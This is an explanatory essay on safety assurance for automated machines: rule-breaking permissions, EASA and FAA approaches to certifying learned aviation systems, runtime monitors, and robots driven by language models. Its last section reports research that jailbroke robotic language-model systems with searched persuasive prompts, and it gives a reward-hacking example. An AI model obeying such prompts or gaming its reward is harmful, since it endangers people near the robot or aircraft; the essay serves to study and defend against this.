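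The original rulebooks also compare outcomes as if they were known. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) and *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) extend rulebooks to uncertain outcomes. This is necessary because software can rarely determine with certainty that a shape in the dust is a person.

### Should a machine have the same permission as a person?

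All these methods depend on somebody writing the exception or the ranking beforehand. A pilot's emergency permission is much broader, because it covers situations that nobody has described. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) models vehicles that can obey or violate road rules, but it leaves to future work the question of what a vehicle should do when a human driver might decide to break a rule.

The main argument for letting a machine break rules when necessary is that the people who wrote the rules expected a person to do so. A pilotless aircraft that obeyed every rule literally would be more restricted than a pilot, and in some emergencies it would be more dangerous. If its engine failed, it might have to wait for a controller's clearance when a pilot would already be turning towards the runway.

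Opponents reply that a machine can't reliably recognise a true exception. This is a serious problem because true exceptions are rare. Suppose that one situation in 100,000 justifies breaking a rule, and that the machine recognises 99% of these but also mistakes one in 1,000 ordinary situations for an exception. In ten million situations, it would break the rules correctly 99 times and needlessly about 10,000 times. Pilots make such mistakes too, but a software fault could affect every aircraft that uses the same version.

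They also argue that nobody can hold a machine accountable. This seems less persuasive, since the law can hold the manufacturer or operator responsible instead. But accountability does give people a reason to be careful. A pilot who may have to write a report is less likely to interpret the permission too broadly, and a manufacturer needs a similar reason to write cautious software.

The opponents want the machine to stop or hand over to a person instead. That works for most tractors, but a pilotless aircraft in flight would depend on an operator who may not be ready to take over.

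The American rules for newer reactors suggest a compromise. When a plant adjusts its output to follow demand for electricity, the Code of Federal Regulations lets an automated control system refuse requests that could threaten safe operation. But only a licensed person may approve an emergency departure from the licence. A needless departure could remove a protection the public depends on, which is worse than losing some electricity to a needless refusal.

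Other machines could work the same way. They could choose to be more cautious than their rules require, but to be less cautious they would need a person's approval or an exception that engineers had written and tested. This wouldn't settle every case. At Überlingen, neither climbing nor descending was the cautious choice until the crew knew what the other aircraft would do.

### What evidence would decide it

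In aviation, researchers could take past emergencies in which pilots broke the rules, mix them with many ordinary flights that looked similar, and run them through the software. The software should get only the information its sensors would have had. Experienced pilots could then judge each decision without knowing whether a person or the software had made it. If the software broke the rules when necessary and almost never otherwise, it would be hard to justify denying it permission to break them. Official reports wouldn't be enough for this test, because US pilots have to write one only when the regulator asks.

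For reactors, the best evidence would be past departures from licence conditions. If engineers could have written most of these exceptions in advance, they should add them to the rules, and the automation would need no general permission to depart from them. If the decisions depended on something that no instrument measured, such decisions should stay with the senior operator. For inspection robots, operators could compare the effects of stopping in high radiation with those of driving out, including the dose to anyone who has to recover the robot.

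Factories need to know how often a stopped machine made an injury worse, and how often a machine hurt someone by moving after it should have stopped. Several of the deaths Layne describes involved machines that started unexpectedly, which is a good reason to keep a stopped robot arm still unless a person releases it. Tests with an artificial forearm fitted with force sensors could show whether it would be safer for the robot arm to back away automatically.

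Tractor manufacturers could record every time a tractor stopped, whether stopping made things worse, and how long someone took to arrive. A tractor that stops in the path of a grass fire, for instance, should probably move. If such cases are few and the tractor's sensors can easily recognise them, engineers can write exceptions for them. If they are hard to recognise but someone can usually get there within a few minutes, the tractor should stay where it is and call for help.

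## Can systems that learn be approved for safety-critical work?

Engineers can write an exception that lets a tractor drive away from a grass fire, but the tractor must first recognise the fire, usually with a learned component. Regulators have approved safety-critical software for decades, but programmers wrote the rules for almost all of it.

### Why approval is difficult

For conventional aircraft software, engineers write requirements, connect the program's behaviour to them, and test that it meets each one. Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that they also check what happens when inputs are invalid or equipment fails. An inspector can ask what a particular line of code is for.

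A neural network consists mostly of numbers that training has adjusted, often millions of them. Engineers can write the requirement "detect gliders", but they can't find the part of the network that meets it. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* concludes that certification built around requirements is therefore unsuitable for such systems.

A network can also fail in conditions its training data didn't cover. Military Aerospace mentions rare weather, unusual equipment failures and incomplete sensor data. A network that learned to spot aircraft against blue sky may miss one against a snowy hillside, and it may report an empty sky with high confidence. Conventional software also goes wrong in conditions nobody planned for, but engineers can usually work out from the code what it will do.

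The natural response is to test the network for a very long time. Aviation regulators generally want any failure that could destroy an airliner to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. If failures occur at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of getting through T hours without one is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, testers need enough failure-free hours to bring that chance down to 5%:

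e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln 20 ÷ λ, or about 3 ÷ λ

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one machine running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 1 in a million hours | 3 million | 342 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years |

A thousand machines running continuously would still need 342 years to complete the three billion hours in the last row. A single failure during that time would raise the total to about 4.7 billion hours. Strictly, the count also starts again whenever the developer retrains the network, because the new network may behave differently. The test conditions also have to resemble real use, since hours over a desert would provide little evidence of how the system performs in snow.

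Ordinary software has the same problem. Nobody could test a flight-control program for three billion hours, as Butler and Finelli pointed out in 1993. Regulators approve such programs because the requirements, the code and the inspections provide the rest of the evidence. Much of that evidence is missing for a learned component, so a regulator has to find something to replace it.

### EASA's four levels

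EASA's approach begins with how work is divided between the machine and a person. EASA's paper for Asian and Pacific regulators describes four levels (EASA, 2026). The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Level | Division of work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision | Sorting engine data for later study |
| 1 | AI helps a person to perceive or decide | Warning a pilot about a nearby glider |
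| 2 | AI decides or acts while a person oversees it | Starting a go-around that the pilot can override |
| 3 | AI acts with little or no human intervention | Flying an aircraft with no pilot |

The levels measure how much authority a system has, and a system with little authority can still be dangerous. A Level 1 system that points a pilot towards the wrong runway in fog could kill everyone on board, even though the pilot makes every decision. EASA therefore also grades systems by how much damage a failure could cause, and asks for more evidence when that damage is greater.

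### Learning assurance, step by step

EASA replaces tracing every line of code with "learning assurance", which moves much of the scrutiny from the program to the data and the training. Conventional development follows a V, with requirements down one side and tests up the other. EASA adds a second V for the learning, making a W, which it has used since its first concept paper in 2021.

Take an invented system that watches for other aircraft through a camera. Roughly, its developer would go through these steps:

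1. **Define the conditions.** The developer states where the system has to work, for instance in daylight, with at least 5 km of visibility and a clean lens. EASA's term for this description is the operational design domain.
2. **Collect the data.** The images must have correct labels and cover the whole domain. Five kinds of weather, four positions of the sun, six backgrounds and ten types of aircraft make 1,200 combinations. A hundred examples of each would take 120,000 images.
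3. **Train the network.** The developer has to avoid a network so simple that it misses real patterns, or so closely fitted to its examples that it does badly on others.
4. **Test it on new data.** The test images must play no part in the training. The developer also makes small changes, such as added glare, to check that they don't upset the result.
5. **Install it and test again.** Aircraft computers may store the network's numbers less precisely than the computers that trained it, which could turn a borderline detection into a miss.
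6. **Test the whole system, then watch it in service.** The developer checks the camera, network and display together against the original requirements. After approval, the operator looks for signs that conditions have drifted away from the training data.

Daedalean, a Swiss company that developed a real system of this kind, verifies its algorithm on separate data and then locks it. Bas Gouverneur, then the company's chief executive, told Vertical that the aircraft never learns "on the fly" and that the system is essentially deterministic. Locking matters because otherwise the network in the air might not be the one that the regulator examined. But a deterministic network only gives the same answer each time it gets the same image, so one that has learned to overlook white gliders against snow will do so consistently.

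The least convincing part of learning assurance is the operational design domain. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about EASA's latest concept paper, the agency treats the domain as a "proxy" for traceability. If engineers can't trace an output to a rule, they can at least show that it occurred under conditions the developer declared. But that shows only that the system was meant to handle those conditions. The developer may also have left out a condition, such as insects on the lens, because nobody realised it affected the network.

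Developers have had little help in drawing these boundaries. EASA's guidelines make the domain central but don't explain how to define it, so *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, from the German Aerospace Center, proposes a method. EASA has also sponsored research into measuring whether data are complete and whether a model performs well on new cases.

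EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learned system, and aims to limit and manage the uncertainty. That standard is reasonable for a glider warning, but much less reassuring for a system that has to fail less than once in a billion hours, because careful work on the data doesn't show that the failure rate is that low.

### The rules EASA has proposed

EASA published its first proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They cover Levels 1 and 2 and systems that learn from data, with requirements on AI assurance, human factors and the ethics-based assessment. AVweb reports that the comment period ended in March 2026, and that by September EASA had not yet responded to the comments or published its planned second proposal. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows this phase of the work running until 2027.

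The concept paper that EASA proposed on 3 June 2026 goes further by adding two techniques and the highest level of automation. It isn't binding, and EASA (2026) took comments on it until 12 August.

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, with a numerical reward for good results. The program usually practises in a simulator, which takes the place of the training images and needs the same scrutiny. If simulated runways are never icy, the program won't learn to brake on ice. The reward also needs checking, because a program that earns points for landing on time and loses too few for landing hard will learn to land hard.

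Symbolic AI reasons from stored facts and rules, much like the verified agents that Fisher and Dennis build for nuclear robots. People can read the rules, although the conclusions may still surprise them. EASA observed in its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) that aviation's high safety standards were pushing some applicants back towards this older approach. That makes sense for decisions, but the system also has to turn camera images into facts, and neural networks do that far better than symbolic AI.

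At Level 3, the person may be somewhere else or absent. The blog post describes two replacements for continuous human supervision. Under "remote oversight", a person steps in only when the system sends an alert, so all of Bainbridge's problems remain. Under "delegated oversight", an independent system monitors instead of a person.

The paper also introduces a "net safety benefit", which would let EASA lower the required assurance level by one step if a learned system clearly makes flying safer overall, but never where a failure would be catastrophic. There is a good argument for this, because a regulator that blocks a useful warning system bears some responsibility for the collisions it would have prevented. But the developer has to prove the benefit before the system has prevented any collisions. EASA would let systems gather real data in "shadow operations", and it would be sensible to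 require such data before granting any reduction.

### Has a regulator certified one?

Systems that learn apparently cannot yet be approved, at least for safety functions in civil aircraft. The closest candidate is Daedalean's visual traffic detection, which has versions for aeroplanes (PilotEye) and helicopters. It alerts pilots to hazards such as birds, gliders and parachutes, and AOPA describes it as a backup to existing traffic-avoidance systems.

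The expected date has slipped several times:

- In October 2024, EASA's AI programme manager said that its framework allowed a first Level 1 certification in 2025, according to Dubois (2024), in *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*.
- In June 2025, AIN (2025) reported that EASA and the FAA had completed two of four audits and that Daedalean expected approval by the end of the year.
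- In October 2025 the aeroplane version was still going through certification with both regulators. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* later gave early 2026 as a possible date.
- In January 2026 the defence company Destinus bought Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs. Destinus (2026) called Daedalean's technology "certified" in its press release, but named no certificate or regulator.

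EASA's summary of its AI work in September 2026 mentions no certified system. Alerts for runway overruns might be certified before traffic detection, as Dubois expected in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*.

EASA can write special conditions for a single project and has done so, so the lack of final rules isn't what is delaying these products. The products also aren't especially ambitious. The traffic detector is designed to assurance level C, the middle of five levels. On a large aircraft, the usual guideline for a failure of that severity is one per 100,000 flight hours, which a hundred aircraft could test by flying 3,000 hours each.

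Glider warnings are a good place to start approving systems that learn, because a pilot who gets no warning can still look out of the window. A system that lands the aircraft would have no such backup. Suppose a pilot alone spots 60% of gliders and the detector independently spots 80%, so that together they spot 92%. If the pilot comes to rely on the detector and spots only 30%, together they still spot 86%.

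Outside aviation, learned components such as the one in John Deere's driverless tractor already do safety work with far less scrutiny. Europe's Machinery Regulation will soon require an independent assessment of some components of this kind, and the assessors will face the same shortage of evidence.

### The American approach and the ISO/IEC report

The FAA has moved more gradually than EASA. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) favours starting with low-risk uses, working within existing rules as far as possible, and relying on standards that industry groups agree on. It separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. Learning AI is much harder to approve because it may have changed since it was tested.

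The FAA writes an "issue paper" for individual products, setting out what the applicant has to show. Daedalean says it received one in April 2022, when EASA issued the European equivalent. The FAA also worked with the company on a 140-page report about using a neural network to guide small aircraft to a runway.

EASA's approach gives developers public expectations years in advance, but risks fixing rules before anyone has much experience. The FAA's approach lets the agency learn from real projects, but makes it harder for outsiders to see what it will accept. The difference may shrink, because in June 2026 the two agencies agreed to align their approval of advanced technologies, including automated flight decks, although AVweb's report on the agreement, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (2026), doesn't mention learned systems specifically.

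Factories and machine builders look to ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies. Their technical report TR 5469 (2024) deals with AI and functional safety. It asks two questions about a component. One is what the AI does, which ranges from carrying out the safety function itself to having no influence on it. The other is how well existing methods can establish that the component is safe:

- **Class I:** existing functional safety standards are enough.
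- **Class II:** existing standards don't fully cover it, but engineers can identify other methods that would reduce the risk enough.
- **Class III:** no known set of methods is enough.

A small model with a few inputs might be in Class I, because engineers can check its whole range of behaviour. A large network that recognises people in dust is at best in Class II. The report is useful because it lets an engineer conclude that a component isn't ready. It contains no binding requirements, but ISO and IEC have planned a technical specification, TS 22440, to supply them.

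### Letting a simple controller take over

Runtime assurance avoids some of the problem by relying less on the learned component. The learned controller runs the machine in normal operation, while a monitor keeps checking whether a simpler, verified controller could still keep the machine safe if it took over. The monitor switches to the verified controller just before that stops being possible. Lui Sha, a computer scientist, described an influential version of this design in 2001. Safe-ROS applies the idea to a robot, and Auto GCAS does something similar with a fighter pilot in place of the learned controller.

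Suppose a drone must stay inside a boundary and is flying towards it at 20 metres per second. The monitor takes half a second to react, in which time the drone covers 10 metres. The verified controller slows the drone by 4 metres per second every second, so braking takes another 20² ÷ (2 × 4) = 50 metres. The monitor must therefore start switching from the learned controller to the verified one at least 60 metres from the boundary. Engineers can prove that the drone will stop in time without knowing anything about the learned controller, provided that their figures for position, wind and braking are right.

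This also makes testing manageable. If the learned controller fails once in 10,000 hours, and the backup fails once in 100,000 times it is needed, the two together cause an accident once in a billion hours. The developer could support the first figure with 30,000 failure-free hours and the second with about 300,000 successful takeovers, many of them on a test rig. The calculation works only if the backup is no more likely to fail in situations where the learned controller fails than in others.

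The strongest objection is that the monitor must be able to detect the danger. A drone's monitor can compare its position with a map, but a tractor's monitor has to detect a person kneeling in the crop. If that takes a neural network, the monitor depends on the same kind of component that engineers didn't trust, and even a fully verified brake might not engage when it's needed.

Supporters reply that the monitor's job can often be easier. It only has to detect that something is ahead, which radar or a laser can do, without identifying it as a person, a deer or a gatepost. The machine can also drive slowly enough to stop within the simpler sensor's range. This causes more needless stops, so the approach suits a warehouse better than a field of tall weeds.

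As with the pond robot's sensors, the camera and the second sensor have to fail for different reasons. If each misses one person in 1,000, and a tenth of the camera's misses happen in dust that also blinds the second sensor, both will miss about one person in 10,000, rather than the one in a million expected if their failures were independent. The reply therefore works well when the danger is a solid obstacle and the engineers have chosen the second sensor carefully, but it is much weaker when the danger depends on what the object is.

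### Robots controlled by large models

Some robots now take instructions in ordinary language through a large language model, or through a vision-language model, which also handles images. The model interprets the request and chooses the steps. This lets robots attempt many more tasks, but it also creates dangers that distance sensors don't detect. For example, a robot could produce toxic gas by mixing bleach with an acidic cleaner, without touching anyone or pressing too hard on anything.

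Google DeepMind has tried giving such robots written rules, which it calls a constitution. In *AutoRT* (2024), Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues used large models to propose tasks for a group of office robots. The constitution, partly inspired by Asimov's laws, included instructions for the models to reject tasks involving people, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances. As additional safeguards, the robots stopped if the force on their joints became too high, and a human supervisor with an off switch kept them in sight.

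*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, a 2025 paper by Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind, introduced the ASIMOV benchmark, which tests whether models recognise undesirable actions in situations generated from real images and hospital injury reports. The researchers also had models write constitutions and amend rules that proved too crude. With the best generated constitution, the model agreed with human judgements 84.3% of the time, more often than with human-written rules or no rules.

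Nearly one answer in six therefore disagrees with the human judgement. The benchmark concentrates on difficult situations, so this figure isn't an accident rate, and newer models may well do better. But even a perfect score on 1,000 questions would only show, with 95% confidence, that the model gets fewer than about three in 1,000 such questions wrong. A factory robot's protective functions have to meet a far stricter standard.

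People can also use prompts to get these models to break their rules. Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024) wrote a program that searched for persuasive prompts, and used it to get three robotic systems, including a commercial four-legged robot, to accept harmful instructions. Many people in Hexagon's survey worried about hacking, and this kind of hacking requires no access to the robot's code.

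Some of the same researchers later built a separate guard called RoboGuard. A protected language model reads general safety rules and applies them to the robot's surroundings, producing formulas in temporal logic. Conventional software then corrects any plan that violates those formulas. In their tests, RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out under attack from 92% to below 2.5%. The last step can be proved to work, but a language model still has to decide which rules apply and what they mean in the robot's surroundings. The objection to runtime monitors therefore still applies, and is harder to answer here.

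For now, a factory that wants a robot with a large model could let the model choose only from a fixed list of tasks that engineers have checked individually. The usual limits on force, speed and distance would still apply to every task. The robot would lose much of the flexibility that makes a large model attractive, but an inspector could review all the tasks the model can choose.
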